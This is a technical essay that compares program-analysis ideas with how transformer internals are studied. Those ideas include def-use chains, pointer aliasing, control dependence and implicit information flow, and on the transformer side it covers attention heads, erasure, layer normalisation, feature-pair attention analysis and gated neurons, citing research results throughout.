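The known circuit handles text such as "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". A mover head copies a name from earlier in the text. Heads that detect duplicates send information to inhibition heads, which make the mover head attend less to the repeated name, John.

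Merullo and colleagues suspected that such signals use only a small part of what a head can write. A head in GPT-2 small reads a 768-dimensional stream through 64 dimensions. They used singular value decomposition to split its combined value and output matrix into 64 pieces that add up to the original, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. They then scored each piece separately. In one inhibition head, a single piece's score with the mover head was five standard deviations above the head's average. The other inhibition heads showed a similar pattern, and a duplicate-detecting head used two of its pieces far more than the others to reach the inhibition heads.

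A high score shows that a connection is possible, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, the team deleted the highest-scoring piece from one inhibition head at a time and measured the mover head's attention to "Mary" minus its attention to the first "John". The difference usually fell by 7 to 14 percent, though deleting the piece from one of the four heads had little effect.

They also replaced a whole head's output with a chosen point along the piece's output direction. Moving the point one way made the mover head avoid the first name in the sentence, and moving it the other way made the head avoid the second, whatever the names were. The channel therefore carries a name's position, much as a program might store an index into a list.

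The same mechanism limits how well the model handles longer lists. Merullo and colleagues gave it a list of objects, repeated the list with one object missing, and tested whether it could name the missing one. Three of the inhibition pieces together form a three-dimensional space in which different regions make the mover head attend to different places in the list. At around nine or ten objects, the regions become small and start to break up. When the researchers set the three values directly, using the region for the correct answer, accuracy on three-object lists rose from 64 to 86 percent, so the mover head could evidently use a better signal than the model normally gave it.

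The method found no such channel for composition through keys, the kind that induction heads rely on. It also can't cleanly compute query and key scores in models with rotary position embeddings, which many current language models use to rotate queries and keys according to their positions in the text.

### Erasing a value by writing its negative

In the two-unit network, a third unit can erase q by recovering it and writing −q along (0.6, 0.8), which returns the stream to (p, 0). A component that reads along (1, 0) receives p + 0.6q before the erasure and p after it. Erasure therefore has the same role as KILL in the program equations. However, an analyst can see an overwrite directly in a program's code but has to measure how much of a value a network has removed.

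Elhage and colleagues' evidence of erasure came from the weights, for example from neurons whose output direction is nearly the opposite of their input direction. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, followed it in a running model with four layers. They measured how much of a component's output b remained in a later state a of the stream with the projection ratio:

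ratio = (a · b) / ‖b‖²

The ratio is about 1 when b is fully present and about 0 when it is gone, if other writes don't overlap with it. In the two-unit network with p = 3 and q = 5, the second unit's write is (3, 4). Its ratio is 1.36 before erasure and 0.36 after complete erasure, because the first unit's write points partly in the same direction.

Janiak and colleagues looked at the output of one head in the first layer. The ratio stayed near 1 through the second layer, then dropped to 0.12 after the attention heads of the third. Six of the eight heads in the third layer wrote in the opposite direction and together removed about 91 percent of the first head's output. To test whether these six heads were responding to that output, the researchers subtracted it from the heads' value inputs and left it in place everywhere else. The ratio after the third layer's attention was then 0.91 instead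 of 0.12, so most of the erasure depended on reading the first head's output.

Erasure can mislead analysts who use direct logit attribution, a quick way to credit components for a model's prediction. The method multiplies what a component added to the stream by the matrix that turns the final stream into token scores. In the two-unit network, let (1, 0) be the direction that raises some token's score. With q = 5, the second unit gets a credit of 3 and the erasing unit gets −3. Raising q to 10 changes the credits to 6 and −6 but does not change the token's score. The credits are calculated correctly, but someone looking at the second unit alone would conclude that it matters to the prediction.

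The same thing happened in the four-layer model. Across ordinary text, the first-layer head's credits and those of the erasing heads correlated at −0.70, and the erasing heads cancelled about 61 percent of the first head's apparent contribution on average. Janiak and colleagues then chose sentences that the model completes with a word the head seems to favour. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model completes with "bottom". Direct logit attribution credited the head with favouring "bottom" over "top". When the researchers gave the head input from unrelated text, its credit hardly changed, so the credit depended little on the sentence. Credits for four other heads changed sharply in the same test.

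The study covers one head in one small model, so it doesn't establish how common such errors are. Janiak and colleagues recommend testing a variety of prompts and using activation patching alongside direct logit attribution. Patching lets the later layers respond to the change, including any that would have erased the value.

### What normalisation adds

Virtual weights leave out layer normalisation, the rescaling step before each attention or MLP part reads the stream. GPT-2's version subtracts the average of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation and applies a learned scale and shift. Elhage and colleagues point out that analysts can fold all of this into the neighbouring weights except the division, because the divisor depends on everything in the stream.

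A component can therefore influence a reader even when the virtual weight between them is zero. Suppose, for simplicity, that normalisation just divides the stream by its length. With p = 3 and q = 5, the stream is (6, 4), its length is about 7.2, and the reader along (1, 0) receives about 0.83. Now let another unit add 5 along (0, 1), which is perpendicular to the reader's direction, so the virtual weight between them is zero. The stream becomes (6, 9), its length rises to about 10.8, and the reader receives about 0.55, a third less than before.

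Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, removed every normalisation layer from all the GPT-2 models. The largest model's cross-entropy loss, a measure of prediction error, rose by only 0.03. In the altered models, virtual weights describe the connections through the stream without a changing divisor. They also found that GPT-2's "confidence neurons", which adjust the confidence of the model's predictions, became inactive. This makes sense if these neurons work mainly by changing the divisor, as the extra unit does in the example. Analysts of the altered models are no longer studying exactly the original network.

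### Whether a direction is a stable storage location

Olah compares memory locations to neurons or feature directions. A memory address refers to the same cell throughout a run, but a direction might represent one thing in early layers and another in late ones. The virtual weight between an early writer and a late reader would still be correct, but an analyst couldn't use one name for the direction throughout the network.

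Several earlier studies suggested that representations change from layer to layer. Shone and Dunlap revisited the question in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) by moving a neuron's output to other layers. They found that the output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

To interpret these outputs, Shone and Dunlap used a tool called the J-lens. Elie's *J-space, open models* informally describes how it works. A researcher slightly changes the stream at one layer, records how the final layer changes, and averages the results over many texts. Combined with the matrix that produces token scores, this average shows which tokens a direction tends to promote. For example, one neuron's output in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes "John" both in a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in a question about who wrote the fourth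 Gospel. An automated description of what makes the neuron fire doesn't mention John.

The finding makes a direction considerably more like a storage location. An analyst who knows what a direction means in one layer can use the same label in most others, and can look for all the neurons that write "John" without starting again at each layer. The architecture gives some reason to expect this. Layers only add to the stream, so an early write reaches a late layer in its original direction, and the late layer would misread it if the direction's meaning had changed. Even when a direction keeps its meaning, later heads can erase the value stored there, and other writes can overlap with it.

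These locations are directions, and in theory they have no special relation to the individual entries of the stream's vector, because rotating the stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. In practice, single entries carry more information than random directions. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* provisionally attributes this to Adam, a common training algorithm that scales its updates separately for each entry, and rules out layer normalisation as the cause.

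A location found in one model also has no fixed counterpart in another. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) compared separately trained small transformers and found that their residual streams differ by essentially a random rotation. A single rotation, fitted on one batch of activations, was enough to transfer feature directions from one model to another.

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Plato's Key*, tested a similar mapping on 12 models with 1.5 to 27 billion parameters. In their example, one model reads "The capital of Germany is". The researchers rotate and rescale another model's internal state at "France", then use it to replace the first model's state at "Germany". The answer changes from Berlin to Paris. Such transfers succeeded in a median of 41 percent of cases, compared with 55 percent when the replacement came from the same model.

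## Finding which stored value a read refers to: pointers and attention

A def-use chain through memory exists only if the write and the read use the same cell. Registers are easy to check because each instruction contains the register's name. A memory instruction often specifies only how to compute an address (a pointer), so the analyst has to work out which cells the address could refer to. An attention head also computes where to read while the model runs, but it spreads each read over many positions.

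### Aliases and points-to sets

Two addresses may alias if they refer to the same cell on at least one run, and must alias if they do so on every run. Line 7 of the nine-line program writes `c` to `buf[i]`, and line 8 reads `buf[j]`, so what the analyst can conclude about the value line 8 reads depends on what they know about `i` and `j`.

| What the analyst knows | Relation | What line 8 may read |
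|---|---|---|
| `i` always equals `j` | must alias | only `c` |
| `i` never equals `j` | no alias | only the cell's earlier contents |
| nothing | may alias | either |

An analyst who treats a may-alias as a must-alias will wrongly put earlier writes in KILL and so miss a dependence that exists in any run where `i` and `j` differ.

Analysts usually answer alias questions with points-to sets. An address's points-to set contains every cell it may refer to, so two addresses whose sets don't overlap can't alias. Proving that two addresses must alias is harder, because both sets have to contain only the same single cell. If the indices `i` and `j` can each be 0 or 1, the addresses they select have identical points-to sets but differ in half of the combinations.

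### Value-set analysis

Block-based analysis treats all of `buf` as one unit, so it cannot separate line 7 from line 8. Value-set analysis tries to separate them by tracking the numbers that go into each address. It describes an address as a base, such as the start of `buf`, plus a set of possible offsets. The tool CodeSurfer/x86 describes the offsets by a range and a regular step, according to *Formally Verified Binary-level Pointer Analysis* (Verbeek, Shokri and colleagues, 2025).

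Suppose each cell takes up 8 bytes, and earlier checks limit `i` to 0–3 and `j` to 4–7. Then:

address on line 7 = buf + {0, 8, 16, 24}

address on line 8 = buf + {32, 40, 48, 56}

The sets don't overlap, so `a` can't affect `out`. The step can show that two addresses never coincide even when their ranges overlap, for example when `i` is always even and `j` is always odd.

Some sets don't fit this format. If `i` can only be 0, 4 or 10, the largest step that includes all three is 2, so the analysis records 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. When `j` is 6, it reports an alias that can't happen. Gao and Yin (2025) point out in *BinDSA* that such errors accumulate, and they consider the method impractical for large programs.

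### A pointer analysis with a proof

Verbeek and colleagues found that about 28 percent of the instructions in a typical x86-64 program write to memory. If an analyst knows nothing about where one of these writes goes, it may have changed any memory location, including the return address that the processor jumps to when a function ends. The analyst then can't be sure which instruction runs next.

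Their analysis describes a pointer at one of three levels of detail:

- **Computation:** the pointer equals one of at most 10 known expressions, such as the stack pointer's initial value minus 8.
- **Base:** the pointer starts from one of at most five places, such as a global variable or a function's stack frame, where the function keeps its local variables. The offset is unknown.
- **Sources:** the program computed the pointer from at most 250 known inputs, but the analysis can't tell where it points.

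The first level was enough for 85.2 percent of memory writes, and the second covered about 1 percent more. For the remaining 14 percent or so, the analysis could only list the sources.

Different bases are often enough to show that a write to one region can't affect another, but `buf[i]` and `buf[j]` have the same base. At the first level, their addresses become buf + 8i and buf + 8j. The analysis uses a solver to check whether the two cells could overlap, and they could if `i` equals `j`. It therefore has to allow for the alias, which is correct when the analyst doesn't know the caller.

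Verbeek and colleagues proved their method sound in Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Sound here means that the states the analysis allows for include every state a program can reach through resolved jumps and calls. They first proved that the general algorithm is correct for any way of describing pointers that meets 26 conditions, and then that each of the three levels meets those conditions.

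For the experiments, they wrote a matching version in Haskell and ran it on about 1.4 million instructions from programs such as the text editor vim and the database sqlite3. They checked whether any function could overwrite its own return address or other critical parts of its stack frame, such as saved register values. The analysis ruled this out for 99.6 percent of functions. In 94.2 percent, it resolved every jump and call. In the other 5.4 percent, some remained unresolved, so the result covers only the paths that the analysis could follow.

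The guarantee also depends on assumptions about compiled programs. For example, the analysis assumes that an address in a stack frame never aliases one on the heap (memory that a program requests as it runs), whatever offset the program adds. It doesn't handle multithreaded programs. Verbeek and colleagues state their assumptions and let users change them, whereas other tools often leave such assumptions unstated.

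### Giving up the guarantee for precision

Gao and Yin's tool, BinDSA, has no such guarantee. When two pointers may refer to the same object, it merges their targets into one node of a graph, which takes much less work than keeping a separate set for each pointer. Merging can also combine unrelated objects, so BinDSA skips a merge if one value appears to be an address and the other an ordinary number. BinDSA analyzed the compiler gcc in about half an hour with less than 30 gigabytes of memory, while BPA, the block-based analysis, needed more than seven hours and about 350 gigabytes.

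BinDSA also distinguishes heap objects by the chain of calls that created them. This matters in programs such as hmmer, a protein sequence search tool, which creates many of its heap objects through one helper function. An analysis that identifies objects only by the instruction that requested the memory treats all of those objects as one.

Gao and Yin compared BinDSA's results with the memory accesses that eight benchmark programs made in test runs.

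| Region | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Stack | 98.2% | 97.8% |
| Global memory | 82.8% | 95.3% |
| Heap | 35.8% | 92.3% |

As with BPA's scores, the test runs probably understate precision and overstate recall. The verified analysis had 50.2 percent precision on the heap, but its test was easier. Verbeek and colleagues checked only whether a write went to the stack, global memory or the heap, while Gao and Yin also checked the block and the offset within it.

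Gao and Yin acknowledge a gap in BinDSA that affects the nine-line program. BinDSA can follow an addition to a pointer if the amount is a known constant, and it handles simple loops over arrays. Since `i` and `j` are neither known constants nor simple loop indexes, it would create two new nodes with no connection to `buf` or to each other. The graph would then omit the dependence of `out` on `a`, which exists whenever `i` equals `j`.

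Whether a missed alias matters depends on the task. Gao and Yin used BinDSA to check whether the Windows version of Zoom could reach three known flaws in its bundled libraries, and found a route to only one. That result helps a security team decide which flaw to look at first, but it doesn't prove that the other two are unreachable, because a missed alias could hide a route.

### Attention as lookup by content

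An attention head has no addresses and finds what to read by matching its query with keys. Written out in full, softmax gives position k, with a scaled score of s(k), the weight:

weight(k) = exp(s(k)) / [exp(s(1)) + exp(s(2)) + … + exp(s(n))]

If one key has a score of 4 and another has a score of 0, the head gives the first key 98.2 percent of its attention weight. If 1,000 keys have a score of 0 instead of one, the first key's share falls to 5.2 percent, although its own score is still 4. It would need a score of about 10.9 to get back to 98.2 percent.

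Since no attention weight is ever zero, a points-to set for an attention head would contain every available position on every input. An analyst instead needs to know how large the weight on a position is and what made it large.

Changing the model can bring back the yes-or-no question. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes extra training that removes all but about 0.4 percent of the connections between positions. The removed connections have a weight of exactly zero, so an analyst can ignore them without measuring them. A sparse version of GPT-2 needed 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions than the original to account for 90 percent of the measured influence. But sparse training changes the weights, so the original model may work differently.

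### Explaining a score by pairs of features

For an unmodified model, researchers can split each attention score into contributions from pairs of features. A score depends on two stream vectors, one at the position that reads and one at the position it reads from. We can combine the head's query and key matrices into a single matrix W and write each stream vector as a sum of features. Leaving aside the scaling by √d, the score becomes:

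score = sum over all pairs (m, n) of aₘ × bₙ × (fₘ · Wfₙ), plus bias terms

Here aₘ is the activation of feature m at the reading position, bₙ is the activation of feature n at the other position, and fₘ and fₙ are the features' directions. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) notes that the part in brackets depends only on the weights. It is therefore the same for every input, and the activations determine how much it contributes for each one.

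In the two-unit network, let W leave vectors unchanged, so that the score is the dot product of the two streams. At the current position, p = 2 and q = 0, so the stream is (2, 0). An earlier position with the same values scores 4. Another earlier position, where both values are zero, scores 0, so the head takes 98.2 percent from the position with the matching p.

Now suppose q = 5 at the position that scored 0. Its stream becomes (3, 4) and its score rises to 6, which cuts the matching position's share to 11.9 percent. The new score comes entirely from pairing p at the current position with q at the earlier one (2 × 5 × 0.6). Because the two units' directions overlap, the head now reads mostly from a position where p is zero.

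Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. They obtained the features from sparse autoencoders, extra networks trained to rewrite each stream vector as a sum of a few features, and then ranked the pairs by their contribution to the score.

One of their prompts was "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". Earlier work had shown only that the model copied the name from its first appearance. The pairs showed that the heads attended there because of both a general match for names and a more specific match for the names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers suppressed the aunt-or-uncle feature in the keys at "Sally", the model predicted common names for aunts instead. They had to do this in roughly 3 to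 10 percent of the model's heads. Fewer than half as many were enough when they kept the other heads' attention fixed, so some heads had evidently been compensating for others.

The match between a query and a key can be the information a model uses to answer. Kamath and colleagues asked a model whether a banana is yellow. They found one group of heads that attends from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and another that attends when they don't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads changed the answer from yes to no. In a memory read, by contrast, the address normally serves only to find the contents.

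Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their method explains scores but not the competition between positions. In the example with 1,000 other keys, the pairs behind the score of 4 would look the same whether the head took 98.2 or 5.2 percent of its reading from that position. A pair that raises every position's score by the same amount might rank near the top of the list without changing any of the weights. The researchers could inspect the scores at other positions by hand, but they had no automatic way to find the ones that mattered.

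### From single examples to a rule for a head

The pairs behind one score don't necessarily show what the head does on other inputs. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) studied a head that, among other things, connects the two parts of a year. The model splits 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second part to the first. On individual examples, the pairs matched a feature for "1" with a feature for the three digits that followed, which suggested that the head handled every year from 1000 to 1999. When the researchers tried each year in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only up to 1986.

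They had more success with a head that responds to places. They wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one of the five was foreign. In 98 percent of them, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any other. The head's weights help explain why, since they turn a country's query away from the keys of its own cities. In ordinary text, however, the head often behaved in ways this rule didn't explain.

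In one passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a". The feature pairs showed that the stream at "a" contained a feature for Zambia, which an earlier head had copied there from the name of a Zambian charity. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight on "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. An analyst who looked only at the words could not explain the original weight, because by that layer the position also held information copied from elsewhere in the passage.

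The number of possible pairs makes it hard to find general rules. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) uses 24,576 input features for GPT-2 small, which gives about 604 million pairs. The paper's method shortlists 10,000 pairs for each output it tries to explain, then ranks them by weights or gradients.

Another approach is to train features specifically for attention. The forum post *decomposing the qk circuit with bilinear sparse dictionary* explains that general-purpose features are wasteful here because much of the variation in attention scores is among low scores, which softmax turns into weights close to zero. It proposes separate query and key transcoders, trained to reproduce only the parts of queries and keys that most affect the attention weights.

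In November 2026, the forum author nuppal described such a pair of transcoders for every layer of GPT-2 in *Tracing Feature Circuits*. Each transcoder represents a token with about 10 to 20 active features, so a score between two tokens involves at most about 400 feature pairs. The same features have to reproduce the attention of every head in the layer. Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring models' features, now uses a related method to list the feature pairs that contribute most to attention in the small language model Qwen3-1.7B.

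### Looking up names and variables

A program finds a variable's value at its address, but a language model often has to work out from the text which value belongs to which name. Given "Ann lives in Rome and Bob lives in Oslo", it has to connect Bob with Oslo to answer where Bob lives. Feng and Steinhardt found that models in the Pythia and LLaMA families do this with binding IDs, which are vectors the models attach to both a name and its attribute. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) summarise this work in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* and report that the IDs still work when researchers transplant them from one task to another.

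A binding ID is therefore a little like an address that two words share. A head can use it that way only if its queries and keys can match on it. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) found small subspaces of language models' queries and keys that carry such binding information. Attention scores are high when the features in a query and a key line up within one of these subspaces.

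Wu and colleagues studied a longer lookup, in which the model has to follow several assignments. They trained a 12-layer transformer on 17-line programs, of which this is a shortened example:

```
b = 8
q = b
z = q
#z:
```

The last line is a query for the value of `z`, so the correct answer is 8. The full programs contained chains of one to four assignments, mixed with other assignments that didn't affect the answer. After training, the model gave the correct answer for more than 99.9 percent of new programs.

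The researchers traced the number through the network with activation patching, using values from a run in which they had changed the 8 to another digit. In the early layers, the information that determined the answer was at the 8. In later layers it moved to the `b` on the second line, then to the `q` on the third, and finally to the last line. An analyst would follow the def-use chains in the same order. One attention head took part in both the second and third steps, which suggests that the model stores values in a similar form at each step.

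The model stores variable names and numbers in different parts of the stream. Wu and colleagues found 10 directions that predicted the number on a line and 26 that predicted the variable's name. Swapping only the number directions between two programs had the expected effect on the answer in 92 percent of cases, and swapping only the name directions did so in 87 percent. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model uses the stream as addressable memory. Their account is less complete for chains of four assignments, where the signal disappeared after the second assignment even though the model still answered correctly.

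The model also learned a shortcut during training. It first learned to answer with the number on the first line, because the longer chains tended to start there, and this raised its accuracy from 12 to 56 percent. It later learned to follow chains but kept the shortcut for programs whose answer is on the first line. In most of these programs, an early layer copies the number directly to the final colon, and the chain of assignments has little effect on the answer. Wu and colleagues confirmed this by replacing the value at the colon just after that layer, which changed the answer more than 80 percent of the time. An analyst who traced only such programs could easily conclude that the model doesn't follow assignments at all.

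## Finding dependence that passes through a condition: branches and gates

The programs that Wu and colleagues gave their transformer contained only assignments, so def-use chains were enough to find each answer. The nine-line program also has a test on line 4, where the def-use chain from `b` ends. An analyst needs control dependence to get from the test to `d`.

### Which lines a test controls

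Ferrante, Ottenstein and Warren, in *The Program Dependence Graph and Its Use in Optimization* (1987), gave what became the standard definition. An instruction Y is control-dependent on a test X if two conditions hold:

1. Some path leads from X to Y, and Y post-dominates every instruction between them.
2. Y does not post-dominate X.

In short, one outcome of the test is certain to lead to Y, and another may avoid it.

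In the nine-line program, line 4 can lead to line 5 or directly to line 6. Nothing lies between lines 4 and 5, so condition 1 holds for line 5. The direct route to line 6 skips line 5, so condition 2 holds too, and line 5 is control-dependent on line 4. Lines 6 to 9 fail condition 2 because every route from line 4 to the end passes through them. Line 4 isn't control-dependent on anything, since no test comes before it.

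To do this for a whole program, a tool first finds each instruction's immediate post-dominator, the nearest later instruction that every route to the end passes through. For lines 4 and 5, this is line 6. The tool then looks at every arrow in the control-flow graph from an instruction A to an instruction B that doesn't post-dominate A. Starting at B, it moves from one immediate post-dominator to the next, marking each instruction as dependent on A, until it reaches A's immediate post-dominator. For the arrow from line 4 to line 5, it marks line 5, moves to line 6 and stops. It ignores the arrow from line 4 to line 6 because line 6 post-dominates line 4.

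### Influence from a line that did not run

Research on this kind of influence began with secrecy. Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) provided a mathematical framework for rules about where confidential information may go. A year later, Denning and Denning (1977), in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, showed how a compiler could check such rules before a program runs. They distinguished explicit flows, such as copying a value, from implicit flows. Their example of an implicit flow, slightly rewritten, is:

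```
y = 1
if x == 0:
    y = 0
```

If `x` can only be 0 or 1, `y` always ends up equal to `x`, even when `x` is 1 and the last line doesn't run. The nine-line program behaves the same way. When `b` is 5, the processor skips line 5 and `d` keeps the value 0, which reveals that `b` is at most 10. A tool that labels only what the executed instructions write would label nothing in the skipped code.

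Denning and Denning avoided this problem by checking all the code under a test, whether or not it would run. If the test reads a confidential variable, every variable that the code might write has to be confidential too. In programs with arbitrary jumps, the code under a test includes all the blocks between the test and its immediate post-dominator.

They found the same kind of leak in array positions. After a program runs `a[i] = 1` on an array of zeros, anyone who can read the array can find `i` by looking for the 1. Line 7 of the nine-line program leaks `i` this way whenever `c` isn't zero.

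Some tests don't appear in the source code. Suppose a program repeatedly adds a secret number to a total and, after each addition, writes the number of additions to a public file. When the total becomes too large for a register, the processor stops the program. Dividing the largest possible total by the last count then gives approximately the secret number. Denning and Denning proposed disabling these automatic stops unless the programmer had written code to handle them.

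An implicit flow can carry a lot of information. *FlowDroid Now Supports Implicit Flows* (2013), a post about a tool that searches Android apps for privacy leaks, gives the example of an app that sends the word "hello" 123 times instead of sending the number 123.

Whether a program leaks is undecidable, as is exact control-flow recovery, so the compiler's check over-approximates. For example, it would reject a program that copies a secret only if `x` is both zero and not zero, even though the copy can never happen.

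### Keeping only the tests that reveal a value

Adding every control dependence to a trace often makes the trace useless. Hough and Bell (2021), in *A Practical Approach for Dynamic Taint Tracking with Control-Flow Relationships*, describe two earlier debugging tools with this problem. One was meant to find the setting that caused a configuration error, but it flagged almost every setting. The other was meant to find the inputs responsible for a failure, but in one application it flagged almost all of the about 15 million inputs.

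Bao, Zheng and colleagues (2010) suggested keeping only the tests whose outcome nearly determines a value, in *Strict Control Dependence and Its Effect on Dynamic Information Flow Analyses*. For example, code under `secret == 1000` runs only if the secret is 1000, while code under `secret > 1000` runs for any value above 1000. They call a control dependence strict when the outcome shows that the two sides of the comparison are equal or differ by a known constant.

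Comparisons such as `<` can also be strict, depending on the context. For example, a loop that counts `i` up by one while `i < end` stops when `i` equals `end`, if its body has run at least once. To catch the influence of skipped code, Bao and colleagues insert assignments such as `x = x` in the branch that doesn't change `x`. These have no effect on the program, but they give the tracking tool an instruction to label.

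One of their test programs plays chess and reads the board from a string such as "3rn2k/2pb1rpp/". The team asked which characters determine what is on square c7. Data dependence alone gave no characters, because the program finds each piece by comparing characters with a list. Adding every control dependence gave the whole string. Adding only the strict control dependences gave "/2p", the three characters that start a new row, skip two squares and place a pawn.

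They compared the three approaches on eight benchmark programs:

| Dependences followed | Marked inputs that were wrong | Relevant inputs missed |
|---|---|---|
| Data only | 1.16% | 75.10% |
| Data and strict control | 7.81% | 7.38% |
| Data and all control | 44.75% | 0.00% |

Tracking strict dependences made programs run 76 percent slower, compared with 294 percent for tracking all control dependences. Only 8.8 to 20.1 percent of the branches in the benchmarks were strict.

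The error rates depend on what counts as relevant. Bao and colleagues counted an input only if every change to it altered the output or made it disappear. By that standard, `b` isn't relevant to `out` in the nine-line program, because raising `b` from 20 to 5000 doesn't change `out`. The test `b > 10` isn't strict, so their method would leave `b` out, and they would count that omission as correct. An analyst who wants to know whether `b` can ever affect `out` would count it as a miss.

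Hough and Bell argue that control flows cause trouble because they depend on code that did not run as well as code that did, whereas data flows depend only on what happened. They disagree that the deciding factor is the amount of information, since the assignment `y = x % 2` reveals only whether `x` is odd, yet everyone expects a tracking tool to connect `x` with `y`.

Their own tool, Conflux, keeps only equality tests and also reduces how much code each test covers. They illustrate this with a function that copies text and changes each plus sign to a space, but stops with an error if it finds a space in the input. Because the function can stop early, its exit is the only point that every route from the test must pass, so the standard rule treats the rest of the function as depending on the test. When the input is "Hello+World", the label of the plus sign spreads to every letter of "World".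 Conflux applies the label only to code that can't run unless the test has found a plus sign, so only the new space receives it. With a further rule to stop labels from building up in loops, Conflux had the best F1 score on 43 of 48 tests.

Many current tools leave out implicit flows. *Taint Analysis via Heap-Aware Propagation* (2026) calls this the standard scope for its type of analysis. *Mystra* (2026), which describes a tool for finding vulnerabilities in JavaScript packages, reports that tracking implicit flows has shown no benefit for the flaws it targets and cites a 36.7-fold overhead in an earlier system. *Attacker Control and Bug Prioritization* (2025) makes tracking them optional. These choices are reasonable for finding ordinary bugs, but a malware writer can deliberately leak data through a branch condition.

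### The test as a two-unit network

A network can compute the same `d` without a branch. It needs two ReLU units and a subtraction:

d = ReLU(b − 10) − ReLU(b − 11)

If `b` is an integer no greater than 10, both units output zero, so `d` is 0. If `b` is an integer greater than 10, `d` is (b − 10) − (b − 11), which is 1. The formula therefore matches lines 3 to 5 of the program for every integer `b`.

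| b | ReLU(b − 10) | ReLU(b − 11) | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 20 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| 5000 | 4990 | 4989 | 1 |

When `b` is between 10 and 11, the network's output rises gradually and doesn't match the program's. At 10.5, the network gives 0.5 and the program gives 1. Larger weights would make the rise steeper, but a finite network of ReLU units can't produce a true jump.

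This threshold network has no control dependence, because it computes both units on every input. An ordinary def-use chain now leads from `b` through the arithmetic to `d`, and this chain exists even when `b` is 5. The analyst doesn't need post-dominators or inserted assignments to find it.

A log of a single run is less useful for the network than for the program. When `b` is 5, the program's log shows that line 5 didn't run, so the analyst can ignore anything that only line 5 uses. The network's log shows only that both units ran, so the analyst has to look at their values to see that they had no effect.

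With `b` at 20, the units are also hard to interpret separately. Setting only the first unit to zero gives a `d` of −9, and setting only the second to zero gives 10, but the program can't produce either value. Patching both units together with their values from the run with `b` = 5 gives 0, the same result as skipping line 5. The two units carry out the test together, so an analyst who doesn't know which units belong together could easily miss it. A small change to `b` at 20 doesn't affect `d`, which also causes trouble for gradient-based methods.

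Engineers who check processor designs encounter a similar property in circuits. A multiplexer receives two values and passes on one of them, depending on a control signal, but the circuit computes both. *DejaVuzz* (2025) explains that tracking the control signal's influence means also considering the value that the multiplexer didn't select. Labels then spread easily, and the usual rules never remove them, so more and more registers become labelled as the circuit runs.

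### ReLU and SwiGLU

Each ReLU neuron in a transformer contains a test of this kind, because it is active only when its weighted sum is positive. The pattern of active and inactive neurons is a little like the path a program takes through its branches.

Most current language models use a different gate. According to *Prox* (2026), SwiGLU is the most widely adopted variant of the gated units that have largely replaced older activation functions, and the Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral models all use it. Each SwiGLU neuron computes two weighted sums of the stream, which we can call the gate and the up value. It combines them as follows:

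activation = up × SiLU(gate), where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

For large positive gates, SiLU is close to the gate itself. For very negative ones it approaches zero, but in between it dips to about −0.28. A SwiGLU neuron can therefore have four combinations of signs:

| Gate | Up | SiLU(gate) | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1.76 | 5.28 |
| 2 | −3 | 1.76 | −5.28 |
| −2 | 3 | −0.24 | −0.72 |
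| −2 | −3 | −0.24 | 0.72 |

A positive activation adds the neuron's output vector to the stream and a negative one subtracts it, so the same neuron can push the stream in opposite directions on different inputs. Gerstner and Schütze (2026) present *GLUScope*, a tool for examining such neurons, and report that the four combinations sometimes have quite different functions.

*Negative pre-activations differentiate syntax* (2025) gives evidence that a negative gate should not be treated as closed, the way a ReLU neuron with a negative sum is. The study looked at neurons that turn fairly similar inputs into very different outputs. In several families of language models, removing just the negative gate values of a few such neurons in each MLP made the models much worse at predicting text.

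*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) compares what neurons detect with what they write. Across 12 language models, many neurons write along the same direction they detect in the stream. These neurons mostly strengthen what they detect in the early-middle layers and tend more towards removing it in later layers.

In November 2026, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues studied the SwiGLU neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. An analyst who looks only for strong positive activations will therefore miss much of what a neuron does. Removing the weakest 92.2 percent of activations on each run raised the model's loss by only 2.9 percent.

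With that result, the analyst can almost say again that a part did not run, but has to choose a cutoff, and strength is an imperfect measure of importance. Tigges and colleagues also describe restoring the model's reasoning with double-negative activations, the combination in the table's last row. Removing weak activations would tend to affect these first, because a negative gate passes on at most 28 percent of the up value.

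### Competition for attention

Softmax selects among positions, but it rarely puts all the weight on one. If something lowers the score of a position that holds the right answer, the head may read mostly from a wrong position, even though the value at the right one hasn't changed.

This resembles an implicit flow in the broad sense that Hough and Bell use, where one value selects another without becoming part of it. An analyst who freezes the attention weights and follows only the copied values will find where the answer came from, but not why the head read it from there.

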